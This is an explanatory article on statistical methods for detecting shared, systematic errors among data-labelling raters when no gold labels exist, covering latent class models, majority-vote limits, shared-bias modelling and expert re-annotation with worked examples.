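# Detecting systematic rater errors when no gold labels exist

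## Raters, gold labels and errors that raters share

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching human judgments to data so that they can be used to train or test a computer system. A *rater* looks at an *item* (a text, an image, an answer from a chatbot, a pair of answers) and records a label, such as whether a message is spam, whether a scan shows a tumour, or which of two answers is better. The standard remedy for raters' mistakes is to ask several raters about the same item and combine their labels, which works well when people make mistakes separately but does nothing when most of them make the same one. Shared mistakes are also hard to find, because the obvious way to catch a wrong label is to compare it with the right one, which often nobody has. Researchers in survey methodology, educational testing and machine learning have developed several ways to look for shared mistakes without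 an answer key.

### How people produce labels

Much labelling takes place on online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a fairly ordinary set-up there. Three workers judged each example, giving a yes-or-no label, their confidence and a short explanation. The researchers admitted only workers with at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%, then read every submission and rejected 1,163 of the 2,363, mostly for empty explanations or pasted text. Such screening catches people who do not do the work, but a careful worker with a false belief can still pass it.

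*Aggregation* turns several raters' labels into one. Majority vote is the simplest method. A statistical model can do better by giving more weight to better raters. The classic model, by Dawid and Skene (1979), estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together. It assumes conditional independence, meaning that if you already know an item's true label, one rater's mistake doesn't help predict another's. Shared mistakes violate that assumption.

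Chatbot developers collect a different kind of label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a language model towards answers people like, a rater reads a prompt with two answers and says which is better. The two answers and the label for the preferred one form a *preference pair*. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raters often answer on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers commonly reduce to a choice between A and B before training.

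A *reward model* then learns to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score r and, in the usual Bradley–Terry form, models the probability that a rater prefers A to B as 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The procedure doesn't check whether answers are true. According to the textbook, the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

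Some preference data sets keep labels from several raters per pair, but most do not. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for its experiments, has four labels for each of its 10,461 pairs, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowd workers. Its official overall label is the majority vote of the four. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that the major public data sets have either a single rater per pair or a single consensus label, so later users cannot tell whether anyone disagreed.

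### Why gold labels are often missing

A *gold label* is a label that people trust as correct and use to score other labels. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise every project to secure gold labels for a subset of its data, ideally from domain experts or objective records. They warn that even a carefully made gold subset may contain errors. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) note that a project with the truth for every item would not need raters.

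Cost is the most common obstacle to getting gold labels. According to the reinforcement-learning textbook, a single human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and specialists' time is even scarcer. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers about their labelling projects, and seven said that constraints such as money and time kept them from using experts regularly.

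No rater can judge an item that lacks the necessary information. A blurred photograph may not show which species of bird it contains, and a transcript may not reveal whether the speaker was lying. Harvey and colleagues call this impossibility and distinguish it from ambiguity, where the problem lies in the instructions. Other items contain all the necessary information but are too difficult for any available rater to judge, such as a very long proof or a large change to unfamiliar software.

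The remaining obstacle is disagreement about the *target standard*, which is what the label is meant to record, such as "factually false" or "offensive to the people addressed". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", a word that appears in many rating instructions. One rater may read it as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Hiring an expert does not help until somebody decides which of these the project wants.

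### A slip, a shared error and a joke

A *random error* is a mistake that one rater makes independently of the others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but marks that statement true on one occasion and false on another because of tiredness or distraction. Four other raters will usually outvote such a mistake. Raters can change their answers often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side 68% of the time. That is a small sample, and some of the changes may come from people who had no real preference.

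A *shared error* is a mistake that most raters make in the same direction on the same kind of item. Suppose a chatbot says, fluently and without hedging, that an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The claim is false, but many people believe it, so five raters approve the answer, and asking five hundred would not change the result. The confident tone may also contribute to the error. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that readers are more likely to believe a confidently worded statement, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same tendency among the weaknesses of preference data.

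In the joke, a comedian makes fun of a regional accent. Most raters from the region hear affectionate teasing, and most raters from elsewhere hear an insult. Each group would give the same labels on a retest, so a majority vote mostly reflects which group has more raters. This is legitimate disagreement, in which the item supports more than one reading and the target standard allows both. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic, summarises earlier research that found raters' beliefs and identities shape what they consider offensive.

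Whether any rater has made an error about the joke depends on what the label should record. If it should record "offensive to the people addressed", raters from elsewhere have made a shared error. If it should record "offensive to the rater", nobody has erred, and the mistake is forcing one label onto two sincere answers. If it should record "breaks the platform's written rule against mocking accents", the raters who found the joke affectionate may be wrong. Similarly, raters' approval of the Great Wall answer is an accurate record of what people prefer, but it becomes an error when a developer treats it as evidence that the answer is true.

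Papers define "systematic error" differently. Fang and colleagues call an error systematic when labels depart from the intended concept in a consistent and predictable way, and shared errors are of that type. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the ambiguity inherent in a task, which is closer to the joke example than to the Great Wall example.

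Chew and colleagues put the distinctions into symbols. On an underlying scale, the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t is

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the true value, β_j the error that comes from the item itself, ρ_i the rater's standing tendency (too strict, say, or short of medical knowledge) and σ_ijt a passing lapse. Averaging over many raters and occasions shrinks σ towards zero, and shrinks ρ as well so far as the raters' tendencies point in different directions. It leaves μ_j + β_j. For tasks like judging the joke, the model replaces the single truth μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is rater i's own stable reading of the item.

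Their application of the model can also miss errors that raters share. They fit it to *VariErr NLI*, a set of 500 sentence pairs with four raters each, whose makers used raters' written explanations to separate error from valid variation. In the version with a single truth, they use the raters' consensus in place of μ_j and count any label that differs from it as an error. An item on which all four raters give the same wrong label is therefore treated as having no errors.

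### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a label is *reliable* if different raters, or the same rater on another day, would give the same label, and *valid* if it records what the target standard requires. Random error lowers reliability. Shared error can lower validity while leaving reliability unchanged or even raising it, as with the five raters who all approve the Great Wall answer.

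Labelling projects mostly measure reliability. Harvey and colleagues found that teams rely on agreement between raters as their main sign of quality, although raters may agree because they all misread the concept or follow an unclear instruction in the same way. Four of the study's ten interviewees acknowledged that high agreement does not mean the labels are correct, but interviewees generally felt they needed it for outsiders to accept their data. Projects also measure reliability only partly. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, of which 56 reported whether raters agreed with themselves over time.

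A rater's consistency with herself does not establish validity either. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every retest while measuring the wrong thing. Inconsistency can also be systematic. In two data sets of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency tended in a particular direction, and that dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The reversals do not show which verdicts were right, but purely random error would not be expected to favor one direction.

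A simulation by Fang and colleagues shows that a systematic error can leave an estimated slope unchanged. In their data, the true slope between a score and an outcome was 0.50. Random error in the score reduced the estimated slope to 0.29. When a systematic error raised every score by one unit, the estimate was 0.49, the same as with perfect scores, so an analyst could not have detected the error from the slope alone.

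### Five raters

Take a yes-or-no question and five raters, each right 70% of the time, whose mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three raters are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The sum is 0.837, so the vote is right about 84% of the time. Adding more raters improves it further. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) states that if each voter is independently right with probability above one half, the probability of a correct majority tends to one as the number of voters grows.

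Now suppose that one tenth of the items mislead every rater into a wrong answer, and that nothing changes on the rest. The majority is then right on 0.9 × 0.837 = 0.753, or about 75%, of all items, and adding raters can only bring this closer to 90%.

| Raters voting | All errors independent | Everyone wrong on one item in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 11 | 92% | 83% |
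| 21 | 97% | 88% |
| Limit | 100% | 90% |

Raising the accuracy of the raters in the right-hand column from 63% to 70% overall, or about 78% on the ordinary items, makes them individually as accurate as the independent raters. A majority of five is then correct on 83% of items, compared with 84% for the independent panel. At this size, the two panels are very hard to tell apart by accuracy, even with the answer key, but the right-hand panel's accuracy still cannot exceed 90%.

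A trap item can mislead the majority without misleading every rater. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of getting such an item right, the majority is right 32% of the time with five raters and only 17% with 21, so adding raters makes the label worse. Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) derives both the benefit and the harm of adding raters from one elementary inequality. For n independent raters of accuracy p, e^(−2n(p − ½)²) is an upper bound on the majority's chance of being wrong when p is above one half, and on its chance of being right when p is below one half. A shared cause of error that can push the raters' accuracy below one half on some items therefore sets a minimum error rate that adding raters cannot remove.

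Dependence between raters can also limit the accuracy of a majority vote when no fixed set of items misleads them. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an example in which a number t is drawn uniformly between ε and 1, and every voter is then right with probability t. When ε is 0.1, a single voter is right 55% of the time, and the majority's accuracy stays below 56% however many people vote.

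The size of the effect varies by task. *NoiseBench* (2024) uses labels from 47 crowd workers who marked names of people, places and organisations in about 400 news articles. Majority voting left 36.6% of the labels wrong. The benchmark also includes an ideal vote, which takes the correct label whenever any worker gave it, and this still left 15.3% wrong. In those cases no worker had the right answer, so no voting scheme that picks among the workers' labels could have recovered it. The 15.3% is not necessarily all shared error in the strict sense, since a few workers can all miss a hard name by coincidence or miss it in different ways. Some of the other 21 points, where a minority was right but lost the vote, may well be shared error.

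### Where the missing information comes from

The labels contain only the sum of truth and shared error, so a test for shared error must use something outside the labels. The practical tests use five such things.

- A better judge. Somebody with more expertise, time or reference material labels a random sample of the items again, and the gap between the two sets of labels estimates the error rate. The estimate is only as good as the judge, who may also believe in the Great Wall.
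- Random assignment. Chance decides which raters see which instructions or context. If the groups' labels differ by more than chance allows, the instructions caused the difference, and nobody needs to know the right answer to see it. A false belief that every group holds will not show.
- A known invariance. Some changes to an item should not affect its label, such as swapping the order of two answers or replacing one person's name with another's. When the label moves anyway, at least one of the two labels is wrong.
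- A second group of raters. People with a different background label the same items, and the analyst looks for items on which the groups part ways after allowing for one group being stricter in general.
- A view of which features are irrelevant. If raters reliably favour longer answers, and length should not count, the pattern is suspicious. The judgment that length should not count comes from the analyst, and it can be mistaken.

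Several of these checks must be planned before the labels are collected. Ghafouri and colleagues say a data set needs equivalent items in different wordings to test for framing, randomised presentation to test for order effects, and rater identities with several items per concept to test whether raters interpret the concept alike. A data set with one anonymous consensus label per item supports none of these tests, so its owner can only pay for new labels or search the existing ones for suspicious patterns.

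## Why agreement among raters cannot reveal a shared error

If a data set keeps every rater's label, it shows how often each pair of raters agrees, which a majority vote ignores. A statistical model can use these patterns to estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key. But raters who share a mistake agree just as they would if the label were right, so the model treats the mistake as correct.

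### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records, where nobody may know the patient's true answer. Their model gives each item i a hidden class, such as "true" or "false", and class k occurs with frequency π_k. Each rater j has an error table θ_j, whose entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that the rater records l when the hidden class is k. For a yes-or-no question the table comes down to two numbers: how often the rater approves a false claim and how often she rejects a true one. Under conditional independence, the probability of a set of labels on one item is

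P(y_1, …, y_n) = Σ_k π_k × θ_1(k, y_1) × … × θ_n(k, y_n)

Suppose half of all claims are true, Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carla are right 60% of the time. Ana approves a claim and the other two reject it. The odds that it is true are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1, so the model assigns the claim an 80% probability of being true even though the majority rejected it.

Nobody knows the error tables in advance, so Dawid and Skene estimate them by expectation-maximization. The method can start with the majority votes as a guess at the classes. It uses the guessed classes to work out each rater's error table by counting, then uses the tables to recompute how probable each class is for each item. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

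An analyst can estimate Ana's skill only from how often the raters agree. A rater's edge over guessing is a = 2p − 1, where p is her accuracy on both kinds of claim. Two independent raters agree with probability (1 + a₁a₂)/2. Ana's edge is 0.8 and the other two raters' edges are 0.2, so Ana agrees with each of them 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. From these percentages alone, the analyst can recover the products of the edges, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and then Ana's edge, √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8. But the same percentages also fit three raters who are wrong more often than right, with edges of −0.8, −0.2 and −0.2, so the analyst has to rule that out by assuming that people beat chance.

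### Two worlds with the same ratings

The hidden class in this calculation is whatever grouping of the items makes the raters' labels independent within each group. Nothing in the formula requires that grouping to match the true labels.

Suppose three raters judge 1,000 claims, half of which sound true and half false. Each rater independently approves 90% of the claims that sound true and 10% of those that sound false. In the plain world, every claim that sounds true is true, and every claim that sounds false is false. The misconception world is the same except that 100 of the 500 claims that sound true are false, like the claim about the Great Wall.

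| | Plain world | Misconception world |
|---|---|---|
| Claims approved by 3, 2, 1 and 0 raters | 365, 135, 135, 365 | 365, 135, 135, 365 |
| Model's estimate of each rater's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Each rater's actual accuracy | 90% | 82% |
| False claims that each rater approves | 10% | 23% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 97% | 88% |

Rating a million claims would produce the same proportions in both worlds, so a larger sample cannot tell them apart. A label-error detector trained on these ratings cannot tell them apart either. Asking raters to predict how other people will answer does add information, which is covered in the section on comparing groups of raters.

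Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, gives the general result, which goes back to Uebersax (1988). Call the class that raters perceive U and the true class V. Let α be the model's estimate of how often a rater approves a false claim, and β its estimate of how often she rejects a true one. If the truth affects the ratings only through the perceived class, a rater's real rate of approving false claims is

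P(U false | V false) × α + P(U true | V false) × (1 − β)

In the misconception world, the true error rate is a weighted average of α = 0.1 and 1 − β = 0.9, which is 5/6 × 0.1 + 1/6 × 0.9 = 0.233. Random labeling gives α + β = 1, so a rater who does better than random has α < 1 − β, and the weighted average cannot fall below α. The same argument applies to β. Under these conditions, the model's error rates are too low whenever the perceived class differs from the truth, and never too high.

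A test of conditional independence cannot catch the problem, even though the raters in the misconception world err together. The test has to condition on the class the model has constructed, and the three raters are independent given that class.

Spencer reports two studies with a gold standard for checking the model. Pepe and Janes (2007) analysed three hearing tests on 666 people. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008) asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about failing or near-failing grades, then looked up the registrar's records. The tests and questions serve as the raters.

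| | False alarms, gold standard | False alarms, model | Missed cases, gold standard | Missed cases, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 40.1% | 12.9% | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Hearing test 2 | 36.0% | 13.3% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Hearing test 3 | 53.7% | 31.2% | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| "Ever receive a D or F?" | 2.9% | 2.5% | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| "Ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade?" | 1.8% | 1.2% | 59.0% | 45.1% |
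| "Worst grade ever received?" | 2.9% | 3.2% | 25.0% | 1.2% |

The model estimated that two of the survey questions missed almost no bad grades, but according to the registrar they missed about one in four. A graduate who has forgotten a bad grade, or would rather not mention it, will probably give the same answer however the question is worded, and the model counts consistent answers as accurate. The model did identify the worst-worded question and the hearing test with the most false alarms, so agreement can help rank raters even when it badly overstates how accurate they all are.

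### The floor under an average

Raters often give scores instead of classes, and shared error then limits how precise an average can be. Let each rater's error have variance σ², and let any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n raters collects n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

Var = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each rater's error has variance σ² and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n raters has error variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding raters shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.2, the variance is 0.36σ² for five raters, 0.232σ² for 25 and 0.208σ² for 100, so a hundred such raters are worth 4.8 independent ones. "Nine judges, two effective votes" (Kohli, 2026) discusses panels of language models; by this formula, nine judges are worth two independent ones when ρ is about 0.44. The formula covers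 only errors that vary from item to item. A bias that raises every score by one point is an additional error.

Analysts also cannot estimate ρ, the correlation between raters' errors, from the ratings alone. Two raters' scores vary together partly because the items really differ and partly because the shared error differs between items. If the shared error is unrelated to the truth, the covariance between two raters is the variance of the true values plus ρσ², where σ² is the variance of each rater's errors, and analysts can estimate only the sum. If the true variance and σ² are both 1, the correlation between two raters is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.5 when their errors are independent and 0.7 when ρ is 0.4. Agreement statistics would therefore improve if raters came to share more of their errors.

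### Two raters and two populations

When two raters answer a yes-or-no question, their answers form a table with four cells: both approve, both reject, and two kinds of disagreement. The four proportions sum to one, so the table gives only three equations for five unknowns, which are the share of true items and two error rates for each rater. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of infected foot wounds, had this problem with two laboratory tests on 93 specimens. Many sets of error rates fitted the table equally well, the answer depended on where the algorithm started, and the researchers set that answer aside.

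*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to get as many equations as unknowns by applying the same two tests to a second population where the condition is more or less common. The new table adds three equations and only one unknown, the second population's prevalence, which makes six of each. The prevalences must differ, because otherwise the second table repeats the first. The method also requires conditional independence and, as *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) explains, error rates that are the same in both populations. If the two raters' mistakes may be correlated, there are again more unknowns than equations.

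Even with six equations, Hui and Walter's method can miss an error that the raters share. If we add to the earlier example a second collection, in which 20% of claims sound true, and two of the raters judge both collections as before, the method estimates every error rate at 10%, whether or not some of the claims are misconceptions. Its conditions hold exactly for the perceived class, so the analyst would see no sign of the problem in the fit.

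Gastwirth and Sinclair (1998) applied the method to criminal trials, as Spencer recounts. Their data came from a survey of American trials in the 1950s in which the judge reported a verdict alongside the jury's. The two populations were burglary and car-theft cases, 411 in all. They estimated that juries acquitted 19.2% of guilty defendants and judges acquitted 1.2%. They also estimated that judges convicted 0.0% of innocent defendants, but the standard error was 39.9 percentage points, so the data provide almost no information about that rate.

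Spencer doubts that error rates are constant, since cases vary in difficulty and strength of evidence. The judge and jury also hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can mislead both, and the method would then tend to count their agreed verdict as correct. It is also unclear which standard of guilt the model's hidden class represents. A defendant who committed the crime, but whose guilt the prosecution failed to prove, is guilty in fact but not guilty in law. The hidden class could be guilt in fact, guilt in law, or something in between.

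### Models that fit equally well

Conditional independence often fails for ordinary reasons. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that medical tests may measure the same substance in the blood, and that all of them may be worse at detecting mild cases. To account for this, statisticians build dependence into the model. A random-effects model gives each item a difficulty that raises or lowers every rater's chance of error together. A finite-mixture model sorts the items into easy ones, which every rater gets right, and others, which raters can get wrong.

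Albert and Dodd (2004) examined whether data can show which of two forms of dependence is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, summarises their work and later simulations. With ten or fewer tests, the two forms are usually very difficult to tell apart statistically, yet the competing models gave substantially different estimates of error rates and prevalence. How accurate the raters appear therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of model, which the data barely constrain.

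Suppose that among 1,000 claims, raters approve 400 of them 90% of the time, 200 of them 60% of the time and 400 of them 10% of the time. With enough raters, an analyst can detect the contested middle group. If its claims are true, raters reject 20% of true claims and approve 10% of false ones. If its claims are false, raters reject 10% of true claims and approve 27% of false ones. The ratings would be exactly the same in both cases. They can help the analyst decide which claims to check, but someone still has to check those claims to find out whether they are true.

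*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, accepts that positively correlated errors would make tests look more accurate than they are. But it argues that independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption and reports no convincing evidence of correlated errors between different laboratory methods. With more than three tests, an analyst can add correlation terms and see whether the model's fit improves. This is a fair test for errors that some of the methods share, but an error common to all of them could still end up inside the hidden class, as in the misconception world.

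### How crowd workers' mistakes depart from the model

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, looked at workers' mistakes directly in seven crowdsourced data sets with gold labels. The tasks included judging the sentiment of tweets, spotting a kind of bird in photographs and telling genuine smiles from others. To test first whether a worker's accuracy depends on the correct answer, they compared each worker's accuracy on the two classes, then shuffled the gold labels 999 times to see what gap chance would produce. In all seven data sets, the real gap was too large for chance to explain. In the bird photographs, the median worker's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between the classes, while no shuffle gave more than 18.

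Dawid and Skene's error tables allow a worker's accuracy to differ between classes, while simpler models give each worker a single accuracy. But the tables assume that all items in a class are equally hard. Burrell and Schoenebeck found that this assumption failed in four of seven data sets, where a model that also gave each item its own difficulty fitted better. Dawid and Skene's model fitted best in the other three. If an analyst leaves difficulty out, the workers' mistakes will look correlated, because everyone who labels a hard item is more likely to get it wrong. Burrell and Schoenebeck did not measure correlation between workers directly, so their results make dependence likely in those four data sets but don't show how strong it is.

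Workers may also influence one another. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite Yin and colleagues (2016), who found a network of communication among workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers tell each other which tasks are enjoyable or pay well, so the people who take a task are not a random sample. Whether they also share interpretations of the instructions is a separate question.

Methods that correct for annotators' mistakes in later analysis are also limited when those mistakes depend on an item's content. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, proposes such a correction and tries it on 3,643 passages from US congressional speeches about immigration. At least two people had coded the tone of each passage, with only modest agreement. The correction needs several annotators, and their errors must depend neither on the true label nor on what the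 text contains. A misconception violates that requirement because it causes errors on particular content. Nakamura provides a test of the requirement, but it needs some labels made by the researchers themselves.

### Shared bias as a rival explanation

In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that judges may agree because they are right or because they share a bias. Their quality-control system begins with a provisional label for an item. At each step it can accept the label, ask another judge to inspect it, obtain a new label, send the item to arbitration or leave it unresolved. It also tracks the joint probability of two hidden facts: whether the label is correct, and whether a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, is affecting the judges.

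An inspector approves a correct label with probability σ(w + d·u) and an incorrect one with probability σ(−w + d·u), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The parameter w measures how well the inspector tells correct labels from incorrect ones, u is 1 if the bias is active and 0 if not, and d is how strongly the bias pushes towards approval. When d = 2w, an inspector approves an incorrect label with the bias active with probability σ(−w + 2w) = σ(w), the same as for a correct label with no bias. Inspectors then approve both equally often, so further inspections cannot distinguish them.

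Suppose seven of ten inspectors approve a label, with the values used in the paper's simulations: w = 1, d = 2, a 70% initial chance that the label is correct and a 25% chance that the bias is active. An analyst who ignores the bias and treats the inspections as independent would be 99.2% confident that the label is correct. Estimating the label and the bias jointly gives 87%. If approvals continue at about the same rate, the joint estimate levels off at 87.5%, while the first analyst's confidence approaches 100%. Yang and colleagues prove that ignoring the bias leads to this false certainty whenever the label is wrong, the bias is active and d exceeds w. When d is exactly 2w, it is impossible to tell from the inspections whether the label is correct and the bias inactive, or the label is wrong and the bias active. At other values, enough inspections would separate these two explanations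 for someone who knew w and d, but near d = 2w each inspection adds very little.

A new label can reveal a shared error if the bias affects relabelling and inspection differently. In the paper's terms, the ratio of d to w must differ between the two. A relabeller with the same ratio as the inspectors helps no more than another inspector would.

The researchers tested the system mainly in simulations where it was given the true parameters. They measured its loss as the cost of the checks plus penalties for wrong or missing labels. When the penalties for errors were heavy, the joint calculation cut the expected loss by 4.65% on average across 25 settings of the bias, compared with a version that stored the probabilities of correctness and bias separately.

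One test used language models as an inspector, a relabeller and an arbitrator to judge 40 claims from FEVER, a data set of factual claims checked against Wikipedia. Eight of the claims began with a wrong label. The inspector and the relabeller read the same background account, which could be misleading, while the arbitrator, a different model, looked up evidence without seeing that account. One claim denied that *The Hobbit* came out on 21 September 1937, the correct date. The account gave 22 September, and the inspector and the relabeller both wrongly supported the claim. The system estimated that this label was 76% likely to be correct, but still sent the claim to arbitration and recovered the right answer.

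The system made no errors on the 40 claims, and the version that ignores shared bias made one, a difference too small to rank them. Sending every claim to arbitration also produced no errors, but with fees three times as high. A fixed order of checks, chosen in advance with the same joint calculation, took identical steps on every claim.

Yang and colleagues also used existing records of language-model judgments to measure how well a second judgment indicates that the first is correct. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark for such judges, later judgments supported 68.8% of correct initial choices and 68.5% of incorrect ones, so agreement gave almost no evidence of correctness. On LLMJudge, another collection, support was 17 points higher for correct labels than for incorrect ones. The usefulness of agreement as evidence therefore varies greatly between tasks, and measuring it required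 reference labels in both cases.

The system also needs reference labels. For the FEVER test, the researchers estimated the strength of the bias from 16 other claims with known answers and assumed it had no effect on the arbitrator. When they tried health questions and gave the relabeller passages on both sides, the calibration questions put its accuracy at 72.7%, but it was actually right 80% of the time. Using the lower figure, the system left every item unresolved, although accepting the new labels would have cost less when relabelling was cheap.

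## Re-annotating a random sample with experts

An analyst cannot distinguish the truth from an error the raters share using ratings alone, so the most direct test is to collect a few better labels. In *expert re-annotation*, experts relabel a random sample of the items. If the experts are right, the difference between their labels and the crowd's labels estimates the crowd's error across the whole collection, whatever caused it. But experts also make mistakes, and the way the analyst draws the sample determines which of the crowd's errors the experts see.

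### The procedure

1. Write down the target standard. "Factually true" and "preferred by readers" give opposite labels for the Great Wall answer, and experts who don't know which one applies will each choose for themselves. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that collectors of preference data often leave the criteria open, especially when the raters are domain experts, and expect a reward model to learn them from the choices.
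2. Draw the sample by chance and record each item's probability of selection. A simple random sample gives every item the same chance. A stratified sample first divides the items into groups and then draws a set number from each, so that small groups are not left out.
3. Hide the crowd's labels. An expert who can see that five raters approved an answer has a reason to look less hard.
4. Have at least two experts label each item independently, and let them record that they cannot tell.
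5. Adjudicate. A third expert, or a discussion, settles the disagreements. Keep the earlier labels, because they show how often the experts disagreed.
6. Compare the experts' labels with the crowd's item by item, and count the errors in each direction separately.

*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when a chatbot should apply a user's remembered preferences, describes a check that follows most of these steps. Two people judged 200 pairs of situations without seeing the original labels. The sample included one pair for each of 45 preferences, with the other 155 distributed proportionally. The two raters agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgments about whether a preference applied. Even so, their judgments reversed the original labels in 16 pairs. The researchers had reworded 112 of the situations beforehand, which may explain some of the reversals. The paper does not describe the raters as experts.

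### Why undisputed items belong in the sample

Experts are expensive, so many projects send them only the items on which raters disagreed. This catches random errors efficiently but misses most errors that raters share. In the previous section's misconception scenario, all three raters approve 73 of the 100 false claims that sound true. An expert who reviews only the 270 disputed claims sees the other 27 misconceptions but not the 365 claims that all three raters approved, a fifth of which are false.

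A compromise is to check a large share of disputed items and a small share of undisputed ones, then weight each checked item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose experts check half of the disputed claims and one in five of the 730 unanimous ones. They will find about 15 of the 73 hidden misconceptions, and each counts five times, so the estimated total is about 73.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, recommend such a design. They warn that if agreed items have no chance of selection, nobody can learn how often the crowd errs on items that look easy. In their simulations, guaranteeing agreed items at least a 5% chance made little difference. But their standard design already gave an agreed item one-eleventh of the chance of a disputed one, so the simulations compared a low chance with a slightly higher one and don't show that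 zero would be safe.

### Estimating the bias

Suppose a company has 20,000 answers, each with a yes-or-no crowd label for "factually true", and experts re-label a random 300. A sample of this size is realistic: the researchers who studied confident wording in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* checked 300 items themselves. The comparison might look like this:

| | Experts say yes | Experts say no | Total |
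|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd says yes | 156 | 30 | 186 |
| Crowd says no | 6 | 108 | 114 |
| Total | 162 | 138 | 300 |

The crowd is wrong on 36 items, or 12%. Its net bias, the amount by which it overstates the share of yes answers, is (30 − 6)/300, or 8 percentage points. To find the uncertainty, we score each item +1 if only the crowd says yes, −1 if only the experts do, and 0 if they agree. The variance of these scores is 36/300 − 0.08² = 0.1136, so the standard error of their average is √(0.1136/300) = 0.0195. The 95% interval is 8 ± 3.8 points, or about 4 to 12.

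Random slips also produce a net bias when one class is rare, so a net bias does not prove that raters share an error. If only 15 of 300 answers are true and raters mislabel each answer by chance 5% of the time, then on average about 14 false answers will receive a yes and fewer than one true answer will receive a no, for a net bias of 4.5 points.

The individual votes on the mislabeled items are better evidence. Five raters who each err independently 12% of the time will all be wrong on about one item in 40,000. If the experts overturn even a few unanimous labels in a sample of 300, chance is a poor explanation, and either the raters share an error or the experts do.

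### Correcting the average

If the crowd says yes to 62% of all 20,000 answers, subtracting the estimated bias of 8 points gives 54%. The company could instead use the experts' average alone, which is also 54%, but with only 300 labels its 95% interval would be about 5.6 points either way. The corrected estimate's interval is about 3.9 points either way, because it also uses the crowd's labels for the other 19,700 answers.

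Tenenbein described a version of this design in 1970 under the name *double sampling*. A cheap, fallible method classifies every unit, and an accurate, expensive one classifies a subsample, which the analyst uses to estimate how often each cheap label is right. In the example, experts confirm 156 of 186 crowd approvals and overturn 6 of 114 rejections, so the estimated share of true answers is 0.62 × 156/186 + 0.38 × 6/114, or 54% again.

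The cheap labels can also come from a machine-learning model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the corrected mean as

corrected mean = (average cheap label over N items) − (average of cheap label minus expert label over n items)

with a 95% interval of ±1.96 × √(s²/n + v/N), where s² is the variance of the differences between the two labels and v the variance of the cheap labels. They trace the formula to the *difference estimator* of survey sampling and extend the idea to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. The interval is valid however the cheap labels go wrong, including when every crowd rater makes the same mistake. The analyst needs trustworthy expert labels on a sample that represents the whole.

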